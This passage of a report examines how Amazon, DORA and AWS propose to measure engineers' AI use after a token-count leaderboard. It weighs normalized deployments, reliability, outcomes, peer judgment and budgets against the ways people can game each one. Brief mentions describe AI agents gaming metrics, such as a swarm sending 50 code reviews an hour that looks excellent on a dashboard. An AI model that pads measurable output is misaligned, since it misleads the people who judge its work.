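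Otto also addressed Goodhart's law. Amazon compares each team with its own past, so it doesn't matter whether the team is fast or slow. This means there isn't always a lowest tenth, as there is under the memo's percentile advice. But a team could still inflate this year's deployments to beat last year's, and a team that was already efficient has less room to improve.

Otto did not explain how Amazon normalizes deployments. In its article on frontier teams, Amazon describes "normalized commit velocity" as commits per developer per week, adjusted for the complexity of the code repository and the size of the team. Amazon may adjust deployments in a similar way. It is also unclear whether the measure that replaced KiroRank is the one Otto described in 2025.

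Published accounts of the definition don't specify what makes code useful or how much AI has to contribute. If one AI-suggested line is enough, an engineer can qualify by accepting one such line in every change.

In *When the Agent Games Your Metric*, Seven (2026) calls normalized deployments "directionally right" but only a first guess. Seven, who used to run Amazon's coding assistants CodeWhisperer and Q Developer, wonders whether the measure captures something real or is just a "slightly harder leaderboard to game".

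### How the alternatives compare

| Measure | What it captures | How people can game it | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized deployments | AI-assisted software that reaches live use | Split releases; add a token amount of AI | Within days |
| Delivery and reliability | How often changes ship, fail and need repair | Avoid risky work; label serious faults as minor | Hours to months |
| Customer outcomes | Whether the software helped anyone | Pick easy goals; mark unsolved cases as solved | Weeks to years |
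| Peer judgment | Good design, sound decisions, help for colleagues | Trade praise; choose visible work | Weeks to months |
| Team budgets | What the team spends | Use up the remainder to protect next year's budget | At once |

Amazon already recommends that its customers measure delivery and reliability. AWS's *Measuring the success of generative AI in software development* lists deployment frequency, average time to recover from a failure, and defect density in the code. Deployment frequency can be misleading on its own. According to Seven, DORA's 2025 research found that 38 percent of teams using AI coding tools deployed more often while a growing share of their changes failed.

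Seven would weight failures by severity and track how much merged code a team rewrites or deletes within 30 days. If that rate is more than 1.5 times as high for AI-written code as for human code, Seven considers it a sign that people are accepting AI-written code uncritically. But in the analysis Seven cites, the ratio was generally 1.8 to 2.5. Ordinary AI-written code would therefore fail the test, so either careless acceptance is very common or the threshold is too strict.

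*One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026), an article about Kiro engineering leader Kathy Kam, adds two more signals: rollbacks, where a team withdraws a released change, and re-prompts, where an engineer has to ask an agent again. Both can reveal poor work sooner than sales figures can. But an engineer under pressure to keep them low could leave a bad change in place or accept a mediocre answer.

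Colleagues can catch problems that these figures miss. Kam told Doerrfeld that without planning, an agent produces something locally optimal that is "not great for everyone else". A team whose program depends on that code will notice, even if the change shipped quickly and never failed. Colleagues can also give credit to an engineer who spends a week helping others and merges no code.

Seven argues that product outcomes are the only measure that resists gaming. Padding token use won't persuade customers to buy more. But people choose how to record an outcome, and a support team can raise its resolution rate by closing cases it has not solved. Counting customers who come back with the same problem would expose that.

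A budget limits waste without anyone having to measure results. If a team has $10,000 a month for tokens and an engineer wastes $2,000, colleagues have less to spend and may object. They have less reason to object if the team loses unspent money at the end of the month.

A manager can detect gaming by comparing several of these measures. For example, a team can increase its number of deployments by splitting its releases, but this doesn't reduce the number of failed payments.

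### DORA's advice on tokenmaxxing

DORA published its advice on 2 June 2026, four days after Amazon closed KiroRank. In *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, Conaway (2026) accepts that a leaderboard can get hesitant developers to try AI and can identify skilled users who could teach their colleagues. But Conaway thinks the harms are greater. They include waste, stress, and developers keeping their best prompts to themselves to beat their coworkers.

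Conaway writes that at DORA "we believe company-wide aggregates are meaningless, and individual scores are harmful", and suggests looking at token use by team, application or use case. A company might learn that agents use ten times as many tokens on one old program as on another, and decide to improve the first program's tests, without ranking anyone.

To measure results, Conaway recommends the outcome measures companies already have, along with the cost per accepted change and how much code needs rework. The data company Starburst, for example, judges its AI use by DORA's standard measures, developer velocity and the time taken to resolve incidents. Conaway also praises Salesforce for counting "Agentic Work Units", or tasks completed by agents. This count is a closer measure of useful work than a token count, but it can include tasks nobody needed.

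Amazon's percentile advice fits this approach if managers apply it to teams and use the figures as a reason to ask questions. It conflicts with DORA's advice if managers compare individuals, as Osmonbekov's account suggests they do, or use the figures in decisions about a person's career.

Conaway also wants a "more even, balanced distribution of tokens". This could spread useful skills, but if it became a target, it would push the engineer with the old program to use more AI whether or not it helped. The article draws mostly on press reports and other people's essays, so its advice is more informed opinion than new research.

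### What Amazon has done since the memo

On 6 November, ten days after Amazon published the memo, *AWS' Colleen Aubrey* (Kerravala, 2026) reported that Aubrey, the senior vice president in charge of AWS's applied AI products, advised companies to stop inventing new AI metrics and use their business metrics. Amazon's engineering leaders have not followed this advice completely, since normalized deployments is itself a new AI metric and they promise in the memo to find better ones.

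Aubrey repeated the point at re:Invent 2026 in early December, saying that technology chiefs care about token counts while business leaders care about measures such as customer satisfaction, the share of problems resolved and how quickly inventory sells. *Forget tokens* (Knight, 2026) reports Aubrey's example of Flybuys, an Australian loyalty program that cut its customer service costs by 24 percent while adding 500,000 members. Flybuys has a little over 10 million members, so its customer service cost per member fell by about 28 percent. That figure is useful to a business, but it doesn't show how much of the saving came from AI or whether the members were happier.

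Aubrey also described watching a swarm of agents send out about 50 code reviews an hour while flooding a Slack channel with questions for people. That would look excellent on a throughput dashboard. Aubrey advised defining the problem and the measure of success first.

At the same conference, AWS announced cost controls for its Bedrock service. Kelly (2026), in *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls*, reports that administrators can choose which models each user or group may use, set spending limits in dollars, and block spending beyond them. A research group might get a higher limit than the accounting department. These limits would stop a runaway agent, but probably not the engineer who pads their usage by $8 a week.

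Bedrock can also send simpler tasks to cheaper models automatically. When one model costs a hundred times as much as another, as with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna, sending an engineer's pointless tasks to the cheaper one saves the company nearly all the money it would have spent on them. But it doesn't lower the token count, so the engineer still looks like a heavy user to a manager who counts tokens.

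AWS offers these controls to customers. They limit spending, but they don't settle whether an Amazon manager may hold low usage against an engineer.

### Amazon as employer and seller

Amazon pays for the AI its engineers use, and when they pad their token counts, the work may take up computing capacity that the company could have sold. But it earns money from the AI its customers use on AWS, including when their engineers pad token counts. AWS brings in roughly $150 billion a year and planned about $200 billion of capital spending for 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, according to Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*. It also sells a range of agents, including one for developers.

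Amazon has a reason to help customers avoid waste, since a company that gets an unexpectedly large bill may cut its AI use sharply, as several did in 2026. Amazon can keep such customers by offering spending limits and cheaper models. Its advice to put AI at the center of engineering also serves its interest in selling AI, but that doesn't make the advice wrong.

A customer that adopts Terkowitz's model of the engineer's role would benefit from adding a rule on whether usage counts can affect pay and promotion. It may also need better measures first. Amazon has spent years collecting data on deployments and incidents, but a customer without such data may have little besides token counts to show its managers.
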